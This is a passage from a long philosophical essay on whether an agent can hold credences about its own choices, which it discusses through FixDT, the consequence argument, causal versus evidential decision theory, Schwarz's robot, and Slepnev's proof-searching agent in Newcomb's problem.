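One can repair the argument by claiming only that the offer makes A more likely, so we can't infer from her response how likely A was beforehand. Rabinowicz objects that this would also rule out credences about next year's choices, since a ticket on those would give her a motive too. We could imagine that she forgets a ticket on next year's choices as soon as she buys it, but she has no time to forget if she chooses the act and the ticket together. He therefore grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates.

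Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal such a credence without disturbing it. The agent agrees to a price for the $1 ticket on A before she learns whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Suppose her credence in A is 0.3. At 40 cents she expects to lose 10 cents if she has to buy, and at 20 cents she expects to lose 10 cents if she has to sell. If she has no idea which it will be and guards against the worse case, she agrees only at 30 cents. Because she could end up on either side, the agreement gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this ignorant, so the arrangement is impractical. But it answers the objection that a credence in one's own act could have no connection with any bet.

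### Does an agent need these probabilities?

Spohn also gave a simpler argument. You choose the act you like best, however likely you were to choose it, so a model of your decision doesn't need the act's probability. Hájek replies that you can have a credence without using it to decide, since credences mainly record uncertainty. He adds that some decision theories do use the probabilities of acts. The evidential formula contains *P(w | A)*, which textbooks define as *P(w and A)* divided by *P(A)*, so the formula is undefined if *P(A)* has no value.

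Rabinowicz thinks evidential theorists can get around this by taking the conditional probabilities as basic and leaving *P(A)* blank. That would also protect the method of listing possible worlds. But it is easy to fill in the blank by accident. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem believes that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers find an empty one. Suppose she also believes that the predictor's forecasts come true 99% of the time, whichever way they go. Let *a* be the probability that she takes one box and *f* the probability that box B is full. Then

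$$f = 0.99a + 0.01(1 - a), \qquad a = 0.99f + 0.01(1 - f)$$

and the only solution is *a* = *f* = 0.5. Two harmless-looking beliefs about the predictor have committed her to an exact probability for her own choice.

Levi holds that an agent can't assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem if the agent knows only how often the forecasts come true. To work out how likely one-boxers are to find a full box, she would also need a probability for the forecast, and that would give her a probability for her own act. He uses the thesis against correlated equilibrium in game theory for a related reason. The conclusion about Newcomb's problem seems a serious drawback, because people who hear the problem find it hard but usually understand that they have a choice to make.

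An agent's probabilities for her own acts can also affect how she deliberates. In a well-known puzzle, a traveller must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts well, is waiting in the city where he expects her. As she leans towards Damascus, she becomes more confident that Death is there, so Aleppo looks better. As she leans towards Aleppo, the reverse happens. Rabinowicz attributes this instability to her changing credences about what she will do. Hájek cites Brian Skyrms, who models deliberation in general as repeatedly revising such credences. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option, raises her credence in those that do better than her present mixture of inclinations, and recalculates until she settles.

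James Joyce (2002) also defends credences about one's own acts, but he says it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". The traveller doesn't commit that fallacy, because she uses her leaning towards Damascus as evidence about where Death is.

Hájek's reply to Levi's argument about rational choice matters most for programs. An agent may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and she deliberates to find out. Similarly, a program like `agent` could contain a proof that it always returns the better-paying number and still need to calculate which number pays better. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees the best option at once, but, as Hájek says, such an agent wouldn't deliberate, so there would be no deliberation to crowd out prediction.

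### What survives of the thesis

Hájek also objects that the thesis makes credences disappear for no good reason. Suppose that before dinner you think you are 50% likely to order red wine. On this thesis, you lose that credence when you start to deliberate, even though you have learned nothing that could have removed it. If you have a twin who always chooses as you do, you can't have a credence about his choice either, because it would give you one about your own. Players in the twin prisoner's dilemma would then have no credence about each other's choices until they had decided. Hájek finds it strange that onlookers can have credences about your choice that you can't, when you have all their evidence and can also feel your own inclinations.

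Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this sort are ordinary. In their example, a detective, Marple, was 75% confident until lunchtime that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is 75% confident now, and she has not yet settled on a new number. Similarly, an airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are spinning. Deliberation is a way of updating one's view of what one will do, so we should expect that view to be unsettled until the updating stops.

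This shows that the gaps are harmless, but not that they have to occur. Liu and Price illustrate this with two imaginary machines that move left or right at random. One tosses an internal coin and can keep estimating how the toss will come out. The other unplugs its whole processor and tosses that, so it can't estimate anything during the toss. Whether choosing interrupts predicting depends on how the chooser works, and a programmer could build one that does both at once.

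Liu and Price's deeper argument comes from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. You normally answer a question about what you believe by considering what is true. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky rather than examine your own mind. Similarly, you answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today. If the guest is still deciding, the second question amounts to asking the first again. His phone might predict the order from his past breakfasts, but unlike the phone, he takes responsibility for his answer.

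Liu and Price therefore defend a narrower claim than the strong thesis. On their view, an agent may have a credence about her act that comes from her own tentative decision, but while deliberating she can't treat the act as something to settle by evidence about the sort of person she is. They concede that the thesis fails on broader meanings of "agent" or "credence". In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, they argue that many of the disagreements are about terminology, including the one between Joyce and the tradition that descends from Ramsey.

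*Prediction and Decision* (2026) considers a case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them and predict that you will go. According to the paper, this prediction is still different from a decision. Both give you a view of your future, but you base that view on evidence when you predict and on your reasons for acting when you decide.

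None of this refutes the observer's view. An agent can have credences about her own acts, in at least some reasonable sense of the word, and she can revise them until one act is nearly certain. But she revises them by thinking about which act would be better. Thinking about whether rain would be better is a bad way to forecast it, so if deciding is a kind of learning, this difference needs some explanation.

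### Beliefs that come true because someone holds them

One explanation is that a decision is a belief that makes itself true. Liu and Price note that Joyce follows the philosopher David Velleman in treating intentions as beliefs that justify themselves. Suppose you will go to the beach this evening if you believe you will, and stay at home if you believe you will stay. Either belief would be true if you held it, so you can adopt either without making a mistake. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. It is compatible with determinism. The state of your brain may already fix which belief you will adopt, but your evidence doesn't require you to adopt that one rather than the other.

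Donald MacKay argued that you are never obliged to believe a prediction of your own choice, however much the predictor knows. If a scientist calculates from a complete description of your brain that you will stay at home, and doesn't show you the result, she and her colleagues ought to believe it. But if she shows it to you and you believe it, your brain is no longer in the state she described, and the calculation may not hold. She could look for a prediction that would come true if you believed it. But her calculation would then assume that you believe it, so it wouldn't show that you were wrong if you didn't. And there would be no such prediction for someone who always did the opposite of what she believed she would do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) extends the point to other predictors, proposing that full information about an agent and her situation will not always be enough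 to predict a free choice, even when she doesn't choose at random.

Abram Demski's *FixDT* turns these ideas into a decision theory. The name, which Scott Garrabrant coined, is short for fixed-point decision theory. Take the program from the beginning, which earns 5 for returning 0 and 10 for returning 1. Let *p* be its credence that it will return 1, and let *f(p)* be the actual probability that it returns 1 when it has that credence. FixDT imposes two conditions. The epistemic one is that

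$$p = f(p)$$

so that the credence is accurate once the program holds it. A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point of *f*. The instrumental condition is that, if there are several fixed points, the program should pick the one with the highest expected utility. In the full theory, *p* is a probability distribution over everything the agent has beliefs about. For things that don't react to its beliefs, such as the weather, *f* gives the same answer whatever you put in, and there is just one fixed point.

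How many fixed points there are for an act depends on how the act responds to the credence.

| How the program acts | Credences that are accurate once held |
|---|---|
| returns 1 if *p* is above ½, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
| returns 1 if *p* is below ½, otherwise 0 | none |
| returns 1 with probability *p*, using a random device | every value from 0 to 1 |

In the first row, a credence of 0 leads the program to return 0 and a credence of 1 leads it to return 1. FixDT picks 1, which yields 10. The program in the second row always does the opposite of what it predicts. Demski handles such cases by requiring *f* to be continuous, so that it falls steeply near ½ instead of jumping. There must then be a point near ½ where *p* = *f(p)*, which is a fixed point.

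The program can't choose between the two values in the first row from evidence alone. If it starts with a credence of 0 and plays a hundred games, it returns 0 every time, and its forecasts are perfect. Its forecasts are also perfect if it starts with a credence of 1. Either way, it observes only what happens at the credence it has, not what would have happened at the other.

Demski shows that a mistaken hypothesis can survive for the same reason. Suppose the program assigns probability 1/5 to the truth about itself and 4/5 to a rival hypothesis, under which a credence of *p* in returning 1 leads it to return 1 with probability *p*/2. The mixture's only fixed point is 0, so the program adopts a credence of 0 and returns 0 in every game. The rival hypothesis predicts this, so the program never lowers its belief in it and earns 5 a game for ever when it could have earned 10.

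Demski thinks an agent could probably learn *some* fixed points, the ones that attract. Suppose a robot's motor turns on with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the robot's credence that it will. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. At a credence of 0.6 the motor turns on 64.8% of the time, and at 0.648 about 71.6% of the time, so a robot that corrects its forecasts drifts up towards 1. If it starts at 0.4, it drifts down towards 0. It would stay at ½ only if it started exactly there.

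Attractive fixed points aren't always good ones. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts how many banks will suffer runs, and its forecasts help cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it predicted, so the honest response is to raise the forecast, which causes more runs. A reviewer of *FixDT* sees nothing wrong with letting agents choose only among attractive fixed points, and sketches how an agent could learn which of two devices obeys it. That may well work, but the robot's motor has two attractive fixed points, so the robot would still have to use its preferences to choose between on and off.

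### Are such beliefs still answerable to the facts?

*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that there is nothing special about beliefs whose truth depends on what the believer does. It replies to people who say that whether "I will go to the beach this evening" is true depends on what you decide to believe. Someone from the tropics who has never seen snow doesn't know whether snow is white, whether it will rain this evening, or whether he will go to the beach. In each case there is a fact that he will learn later, and he can assign it a probability until then.

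The post then lists ways the belief about the beach could turn out false. A tsunami might wash away the sand, or you might catch a cold. Defenders of the self-fulfilling view could instead claim only that you will *intend* to go, but when the evening comes you may not feel like it. You may even realise that you never wanted to go.

These examples refute the idea that believing something about your own acts is enough to make it true, but they don't count against *FixDT*, which first requires the credence to match what happens. If someone tends to abandon her plans, her *f* would reflect this, and a credence of 1 in going to the beach might not be a fixed point for her. The difficult cases are those in which either of two credences would match the facts if she held it. A belief can be answerable to the facts, in that they could prove it false, even when a different belief would also have matched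 them.

The post also answers this, by saying that the belief comes after the decision. You believe you will go to the beach because you have decided to go, so this isn't circular. The post adds that the free-will worries disappear if we adopt shminux's view that decisions are about learning which world you live in. That doesn't fit very well with the first answer, because if the belief results from the decision, then you decide before you learn what you will do, and shminux's view leaves no room for that.

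The decision can relate to the belief in two ways, and "only learning" has trouble with both. If the decision comes first, the agent learns what she has decided, and we still need to explain how she decided. If the decision *is* the belief, then deciding is a kind of learning, but the agent may let her preferences settle what she believes, which in ordinary learning we call wishful thinking. The `agent` that returns 1 when *p* is above ½ can form its belief this way without any loss of accuracy, and if it doesn't, nothing in its evidence favours 10 over 5. Shminux could answer that the code already fixes which credence the program will reach. But somebody has to write that code, and an instruction to believe whatever the evidence supports would allow either number.

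## What does it mean to have options in a deterministic world?

The main support for the observer's view is a premise that shminux's main critic also accepted, that an exact physical state can lead to only one large-scale outcome. Someone who takes one box was in a state that led to one-boxing, and to take both she would have had to be in a different state. The same is true of `agent`, so it is hard to say in what sense the output it doesn't return was ever an option.

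Peter van Inwagen turned this worry into a formal argument, known as the consequence argument. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021) sets out its best-known version. Let *P*₀ describe the whole state of the world at some moment in the distant past, let *L* state all the laws of nature, and let *P* be any true statement about what someone does now. N*p* means that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Van Inwagen uses two rules. Under Rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Under Rule Beta, if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about whether *p* implies *q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

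1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if *P*₀ and *L* are true, so is *P*.
2. So, necessarily, if *P*₀ is true, then *L* implies *P*. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about this.
3. Nobody has a choice about the distant past, so N*P*₀. By Beta, nobody has a choice about whether *L* implies *P*.
4. Nobody has a choice about the laws, so N*L*. By Beta again, N*P*.

If *P* is "she takes one box", it follows that she never had a choice about taking one box.

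Most criticism has targeted Beta. McKay and Johnson showed in 1996 that Alpha and Beta together imply that if you have no choice about each of two facts, you have no choice about their conjunction. Their counterexample is a fair coin that nobody tosses. You have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, because you couldn't make it land heads by tossing it, and the same goes for tails. But you do have a choice about whether it lands neither way, because you could toss it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and redefined N in terms of what a person can ensure. Sekatskaya and Schurz think compatibilists can accept the rules and deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the way the argument requires.

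### Compatibilist replies

A compatibilist can say that if the one-boxer had taken both boxes, the distant past would have been different, because a different history would have led to that choice. On this view, she still doesn't cause the past. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it runs from an act back to what led to it.

David Lewis preferred to keep the past and let the laws vary. He distinguished the ability to break a law, for example by throwing a stone faster than light, from the ability to do something such that, if you did it, a law would be broken. He claimed only that we have the second, weaker ability. In the nearest world where you act otherwise, history matches ours until shortly before the act. Then something small happens that our laws forbid, such as an extra neuron firing, and the act follows lawfully from there. Van Inwagen replied that even this is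 a power to perform miracles. Sekatskaya and Schurz think the word "broken" is misleading, because the claim is only that the laws of that other world differ from ours.

Neither reply is enough to determine which alternatives a person had, since almost anyone could do almost anything given enough changes to the past. Older compatibilists said you could have done something if you would have done it had you wanted to. In van Inwagen's counterexample, a man in a coma would get out of bed if he wanted to, because he could only want to if he weren't in a coma, but he can't get out of bed. In Keith Lehrer's, a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to.

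Sekatskaya and Schurz answer both by restricting what may differ in the alternative world. That world must keep everything outside the person that influenced the act, and it must keep her "personality frame", which includes her skills, stable character and deepest desires. Only her other desires may differ, in ways that fit the frame. So you could have ordered a different meal last night. The man in the coma has no working frame, and the aversion to sweets is part of the other man's frame, so neither could have done otherwise. Someone who values his life above his wallet couldn't have refused an armed robber. Sekatskaya and Schurz admit that Martin Luther is a problem for their account, because he may have acted freely even if he was right that he could do no other. They offer an optional extra clause for such cases.

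On this account mosquitoes and primitive robots have no free will, and presumably `agent` has none either. The decision view could still be right, because it needs `agent` to have alternatives it can compare, not the kind of freedom that would make it responsible for its output.

### "Could" as a label in a search

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers an account of "could" that fits programs better. It starts with early AI planners, which receive a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. One simple method, forward chaining, collects the states that the planner has found a way to reach from the start. If the planner has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels both destinations "reachable" without making either trip.

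The planner has to label its basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. The consequences of those actions then get the same label. If you can throw a rock, and throwing it would break the window, you can break the window. Yudkowsky thinks our brains run something like this search, and that the label feels from the inside like being able to do a thing. The label is part of the search and doesn't describe whether physics allows more than one future. Determinism seems to contradict it because people take determinism to mean that every action except one is impossible.

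Suppose `agent` uses such a search to compare its two payoffs, and returns 1. The search labels both outputs reachable, although the code was never going to return 0. The program can't skip the comparison and return the only number it can return, because the comparison determines which number that is.

Yudkowsky's example is a man who isn't suicidal and is standing near a cliff. He could jump if he wanted to, but it may be physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never produce that desire. Yudkowsky warns against confusing this "could" with the one that expresses probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" doesn't mean I could have one whenever I wanted.

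The label "reachable" is a mark in memory that a planner's program assigns by a rule, so Yudkowsky's description of what a planner does isn't circular, even if "reachable" just means "possible to reach". But a planner with a broken gripper may wrongly label a cup reachable, and to explain the mistake we have to say that the cup would not move if the planner sent the command. So Yudkowsky explains why a deterministic program must represent several options, but he still needs to explain the "if" that makes some of those representations correct.

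John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, similarly proposed in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) that a deterministic mechanism makes the choice but generates the alternatives by using a non-deterministic theory "as a computational device". It isn't obvious that a non-deterministic theory can be accurate about a deterministic mechanism, but the critic in the 2018 exchange explained how it could be.

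### Two levels that agree

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, the critic asked shminux to consider a world described at two levels. At the low level there are exact states, and a function *t* takes each exact state to the one that follows it. At the high level there are coarser descriptions, such as "deliberating". A function *f* gives the description that fits each exact state, and several exact states may share one. A rule *T* takes each description to a set of descriptions that may come next. The two levels agree if, for every exact state *l*,

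$$f(t(l)) \in T(f(l))$$

In words, whatever actually happens next must be one of the things that the high-level theory allowed.

In an example with four exact states, states 1 and 2 both count as deliberating, but they differ in a detail that the description leaves out.

| Exact state *l* | Description *f(l)* | Next exact state *t(l)* | Its description *f(t(l))* | What the high level allows, *T(f(l))* |
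|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deliberating | 3 | has taken one box | has taken one box, has taken both |
| 2 | deliberating | 4 | has taken both | has taken one box, has taken both |
| 3 | has taken one box | 3 | has taken one box | has taken one box |
| 4 | has taken both | 4 | has taken both | has taken both |

The condition holds in every row. Exact state 1 leads only to one-boxing and exact state 2 only to two-boxing, but someone who knows only that the agent is deliberating must allow for both. The high-level theory correctly lists two successors, and nothing at the high level interferes with the low level. The critic was therefore willing to call the high-level states real and say that they cause one another.

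Shminux accepted all of this, provided he could read "true" as "useful". He compared it to the way the laws of thermodynamics emerge from the mechanics of molecules, and called it "a flavor of compatibilism". He objected only to the idea that a single exact state could lead to several high-level outcomes, such as state 1 leading to either 3 or 4, and the critic didn't believe that either.

The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "real" and partly about the word "choice", which shminux reserves for a power that neither of them believes in. But he also said that a decision theory is "an emergent effective theory", meaning one that works at its own level without tracking the exact states beneath it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that making decisions would take magic. Engineers can use thermodynamics to compare engine designs without believing that engines override the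 mechanics of molecules. If decision theory is the same kind of theory, theorists can compare ways of deciding without believing that decisions override physics.

But the two-level model doesn't establish that anyone chooses. The table works just as well if you replace "deliberating" with "coin in the air" and the two acts with heads and tails. The condition is also lenient, because it only requires the actual successor to be in the set. Every row would still pass if you added "has levitated" to the things a deliberating agent may do next. You could tighten the condition by allowing only descriptions that some exact state of deliberation leads to.

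The model helps less with a program that can read its own code. "A computer running this file" is already a coarse description, since it leaves out the voltages in the chips, but it allows only one output. A description would have to leave out part of the code to allow a second output, and `agent` has all of the code. Its options therefore have to come from what it has not yet worked out, as in Yudkowsky's search, rather than from the vagueness of a description.

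### Betting on the laws and the past

Determinism causes trouble for causal decision theory as well as for ordinary talk about choice. In causal decision theory, you compare your options while holding fixed whatever your act doesn't cause, including the laws of nature and the distant past. But if the laws are deterministic, the laws and the past together entail what you will do, so you can't hold both fixed and consider doing something else. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz makes the logical point that facts outside your control can jointly entail something within your control, namely your own act.

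Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* illustrates this with a woman called Jocasta. She believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Somebody asks her whether it does, and she wants only to tell the truth. Obviously she should say yes. To defend this, a causal decision theorist has to consider what would have happened if she had said no.

Suppose we follow Lewis and keep the past fixed. In the nearest world where she says no, a small miracle has occurred, so the laws do not hold there and her answer is true. Either answer would then be true, so the theory gives her no reason to say yes. If she is only 90% confident in the laws, but sure that she will say yes, then "yes" is true with probability 0.9. "No" would be true in the 90% of cases where the laws actually hold, because saying it would have taken a miracle that broke them, and almost certainly true in the other 10%, where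 they fail anyway. The theory therefore recommends saying no.

Cian Dorr and others keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On this view, Jocasta can safely say that the laws hold. But suppose we ask her instead whether a certain event happened long ago, and the event is one that would not have happened if she had said no. She believes it happened, but saying no would also have been truthful, so she again loses her reason for saying yes.

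*Causal Decision Theory is false* includes a case of this kind from Arif Ahmed (2010), in which Suzie must raise or lower her hand. Her monetary payoff depends on whether the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that she would now lower it.

| Suzie | The past determined that she lowers her hand | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
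| lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC, and raising her hand pays $9 more in either column, so under causal decision theory she should raise it. But she believes in determinism, and she knows that everybody who raises a hand in this game loses a dollar and everybody who lowers one wins a dollar. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and pubs, preferred lowering. They included causal decision theorists, who insisted that lowering must also be right under their theory.

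World enumeration lists only two worlds in this case: one where Suzie raises her hand and loses $1, and one where she lowers it and wins $1. Ahmed considers using this shorter table to defend causal decision theory, but argues that the theory can't use it. Before she decides, Suzie gives some probability to each column. Since the causal formula uses the same probabilities whichever act she considers, it must give weight to the case where she raises her hand even though the past has determined that she lowers it.

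A causal decision theorist might reply that Suzie isn't free if determinism is true, so a decision theory need not apply to her. Ahmed answers that the same problem arises when the laws are chancy. Suppose they make some fact about the past 20% likely given that she raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it. Raising it wins $3 if the fact holds and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering it wins $1 if the fact holds and loses $3 otherwise. Raising is again better whether or not the fact holds, yet people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, and people who lower them win 20 cents.

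### Is there a way out for causal decision theory?

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on Lewis's way of comparing worlds. He considers every theory that calculates an option's value by supposing that you take it and averaging over the possibilities that remain. Evidential decision theory and the standard causal theories work like this, though they differ over what "supposing" means.

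Let *D* say that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose you think *D* more likely than not. Let *H* say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with *D*, entails that you now raise your hand. Elga describes two problems. In one, raising your hand endorses *D*, lowering it denies *D*, and you care only about being right, so you should raise it. In the other, you very much want *H* to be true and slightly prefer to lower your hand. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with *H* as the full box, so a causal decision theorist should lower it. Elga proves that no theory of this kind gives both answers. Writing *P* with a subscript for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise or lower your hand, the core of the proof is

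$$P_{\text{lower}}(H) \;\le\; P_{\text{lower}}(\text{not } D) \;<\; P_{\text{raise}}(D) \;\le\; P_{\text{raise}}(H)$$

The left-hand step holds because *H* and *D* together would have made you raise your hand, so if you lower it, *H* can be true only if *D* is false. The middle step is that endorsing *D* is more likely to be right than denying it, as the bet on the laws requires. The right-hand step holds because if you raise your hand and *D* is true, the past determined that you would, so *H* is true. *H* is therefore more probable given that you raise your hand than given that you lower it, and if you want *H* badly enough, according to the theory you should raise it in the second problem too.

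Elga adapts an argument by Toby Solomon (2019) to explain why redefining the states won't help. Suppose you are 80% confident in *D*, and your confidence stays at 80% whichever act you suppose. If you suppose that you raise your hand, *H* must be at least 80% likely, and if you suppose that you lower it, *H* can be at most 20% likely. So you can't also keep the probability of *H* the same.

James Joyce (2016) responds that Ahmed's bet on the past isn't a genuine Newcomb problem. The argument that one option is better in every column requires columns that don't depend on the act, and Joyce argues that this case has none. He may well be right about the argument, but Suzie still has to choose whether to raise or lower her hand. Boris Kment proposes, roughly, that she evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth beyond her influence. Raising is compatible with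 the past and the laws only if the past did not determine lowering, so Suzie evaluates raising at a loss of $1. By the same reasoning she evaluates lowering at a gain of $1, and she lowers her hand. A causal decision theorist who accepts this proposal must give up, for such cases, the reasoning that led her to take both boxes.

*Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* defends the causal theory against Hedden's objections and points out that nearly all its founders stated it in terms of counterfactuals. Someone who relies on Lewis's counterfactuals could accept that your choice makes a difference to the laws without causing them, and so deny that you must bet on *D*. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest, among other things, adding impossible worlds so that the act can vary while the past and the laws stay fixed. That brings back the logically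 incoherent worlds that cause trouble for theories of what a program would have returned. Elga thinks each of the conflicting assumptions could viably be given up, but he doesn't choose between them and says he wishes he didn't have to.

### A robot that treats its choices as uncaused

Schwarz thinks Jocasta's case exposes something odd about how we ordinarily judge options. We ask what each act would lead to and ignore what would have led to it, as if the act came from outside the causal order. In his example, Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. If Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, nobody concludes that he should hire it because he would then be rich. If instead only a brain tumour would make him hire it, we don't recommend the bus for that reason.

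We also expect an agent to know what her options are. Suppose a doctor should give a patient drug A, but someone has secretly put a different drug in the packet. She can't give drug A, so perhaps she should give whatever is in the packet. But the packet might be empty, or a seizure might stop her from opening it, so perhaps she should only try to open it. If we keep narrowing the act in this way, we end up with what Schwarz calls "willings", which seem to be always available and neither determined nor random. He says this picture looks crazy but argues that it is almost correct.

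To explain this, he designs a robot. Wires run from its processor to its wheels and limbs, and a current in the red wire normally raises its left arm. We could program the robot to send the current whenever raising the arm would serve its goals. But if the robot is standing beside a wall, the same current presses the arm against it, which may be useful or disastrous. The robot needs to evaluate sending the current without assuming it knows what the arm will do.

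Schwarz therefore gives the robot a set of primitive motor commands, such as *X*₁ and *X*₂, and wires it so that choosing *X*₂ activates the red wire. *X*₂ is a bare symbol in the robot's database with no logical connection to any physical event, so it doesn't mean "raise the left arm" or "send a current". The robot learns by trial and error what tends to follow each command, for example that the arm usually rises after *X*₂ unless something is in the way. It knows which command it has issued without observing its arm.

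The database doesn't record what causes the commands. If the robot believed that choosing *X*₂ went with a happier past, it might choose *X*₂ for the sake of that past, which it can't influence. The robot also has little use for doubts about whether a command is available. If it suspected that a demon would stop it from choosing *X*₂, we might tell it to *try* to choose *X*₂, but the demon could block the trying too. So from the robot's point of view, its commands are always available and have effects but no causes, although each one in fact has a cause in its processor.

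This design partly helps Jocasta. The commands have no logical connection with the past or the laws, so a robot in her place can hold both fixed while it compares the command for "yes" with the command for "no". But the contradiction returns at the next step, because the command for "no" is supposed to produce a spoken "no", which the past and the laws rule out. Schwarz allows that cases like hers may still stump us. A robot that always held the past fixed would also seem bound to raise its hand in Suzie's game and lose a dollar every time it played. The design suits a world in which people are rarely paid according to what determined their choices.

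Schwarz calls the willings "fictions" and suggests that the best we can do may be to play along with them. Someone who thinks agents only learn which world they are in could take this as support. The robot represents itself as intervening from outside the causal order because its database leaves out the causes of its commands. This is similar to shminux's claim that choice is a feeling the brain produces.

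But without the commands, the robot would have no way to decide which wire to use. Schwarz suspects that the only fully accurate alternative would be to represent the agent as a physical system, which would be far harder to work with, and he wonders how anyone could deliberate that way. The fiction is only that the commands have no causes. The arm does usually rise after *X*₂, and a wall would stop it, and the robot can test both claims. When it compares *X*₁ with *X*₂ on that basis, the comparison is a physical process that makes the arm move, and an engineer can check whether another way of comparing would do better. This favours the decision view, because Schwarz explains away only the belief that choices are uncaused, and a theorist can compare procedures for choosing without holding that belief.

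His solution depends on the robot's database containing nothing about what causes its commands. That is easy to arrange if the robot has no copy of its own program, but `agent` receives its program as part of its input, so it can examine the causes of its output while it deliberates. If it worked out from its program that it returns 1, it would have a proof that it doesn't return 0, and it could no longer treat returning 0 as an intervention with no history.

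## How can a program choose by proving theorems about itself?

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a program that compares its options even though it has all of its own code. This is puzzling because a program that can work out its own output from its code seems to have nothing left to choose. The set-up has two functions, neither of which takes any input. `agent()` returns an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a utility. `agent()` can read the full source code of both.

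Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, with 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes.

```
world():
    box_a = 1000
    if agent() = 2:
        box_b = 0
    else:
        box_b = 1000000
    if agent() = 2:
        return box_a + box_b
    else:
        return box_b
```

The predictor makes the first call to `agent()`, and the second call is the actual choice. `agent()` works by looking for proofs in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

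```
agent():
    results = empty list
    for each proof up to a length limit:
        if it proves "if agent() = a then world() = u":
            add (a, u) to results
    return the a that has the highest u in results
```

Suppose somebody runs `world()`.

1. `world()` puts $1,000 in box A and calls `agent()` to find out what to put in box B.
2. `agent()` starts its search and soon comes to a proof that begins by assuming agent() = 1. On that assumption box B holds $1,000,000 and `world()` returns what is in box B. The program adds (1, 1000000) to its list.
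3. Another short proof assumes agent() = 2. Box B is then empty, and `world()` returns 1,000 + 0. The program adds (2, 1000).
4. The search continues to the length limit without finding any other utilities, and `agent()` returns 1.
5. `world()` fills box B and calls `agent()` again. The second call repeats the search and also returns 1, so `world()` returns 1,000,000.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 use only the text of `world()`. They would go through whatever `agent()` contained.

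The "if" in these sentences is the material conditional, so when `agent()` returns 1, "if agent() = 2 then world() = 5,000,000" is true as well. A proof of that sentence would have made the program take both boxes, so we need to explain why the search doesn't find one.

A reader of Slepnev's post explained why the search shouldn't find a second utility for the same action. Suppose it found one for action 2. `world()` can't return two different numbers, so the theory would prove that agent() ≠ 2. It could then prove that action 2 leads to any utility, including one above 1,000,000, and the program would return 2. But the theory can also prove what the program returns, by recording the run step by step, so it would prove both agent() = 2 and agent() ≠ 2. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search doesn't find a second utility, except perhaps through a proof so close to the length limit that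 there is no room for the extra steps.

Another reader wondered why `agent()` can't follow this argument itself, conclude that it returns 1, and so prove that it doesn't return 2. The argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The step-by-step record of the run proves that `agent() = 1` without that assumption, but the run includes checking every proof up to the limit, so the record is longer than any proof the program checks.

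### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Controlling something usually means setting a variable it depends on, but `world()` has no such variable. If you replaced each call to `agent()` with the code of `agent()`, you would have one long program with no inputs and a fixed output. Vladimir Nesov calls this a constant program, and his *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains in what sense `agent()` controls it.

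The result of `world()` can depend on the agent's choice even in places where `world()` doesn't call `agent()`. In Nesov's example, the predictor runs a different program, `agent2()`, which always gives the same output as `agent()` but may look nothing like it. If you vary the one remaining call to `agent()` and leave `agent2()` alone, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, as a causal decision theorist would say. Slepnev's program avoids this mistake if it can prove that the two programs agree. Assuming `agent() = 2`, it derives that `agent2() = 2`, that box B is empty, and that `world()` returns 1,000. Nesov therefore recommends leaving the dependence out of the problem statement, even when somebody offers it, and making the agent work it out from the code.

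This partly answers the complaint that world enumeration needs somebody to decide which facts vary with the act. Here proofs determine which facts vary, but only where the program can find them. A reader asked what the method adds to replacing each call to `agent()` with a constant and comparing the results. Slepnev answered that it doesn't add much, apart from cases like `agent2()`. He wanted to show that perfect knowledge of your own code needn't stop you from considering actions you don't take, and he called the algorithm completely impractical.

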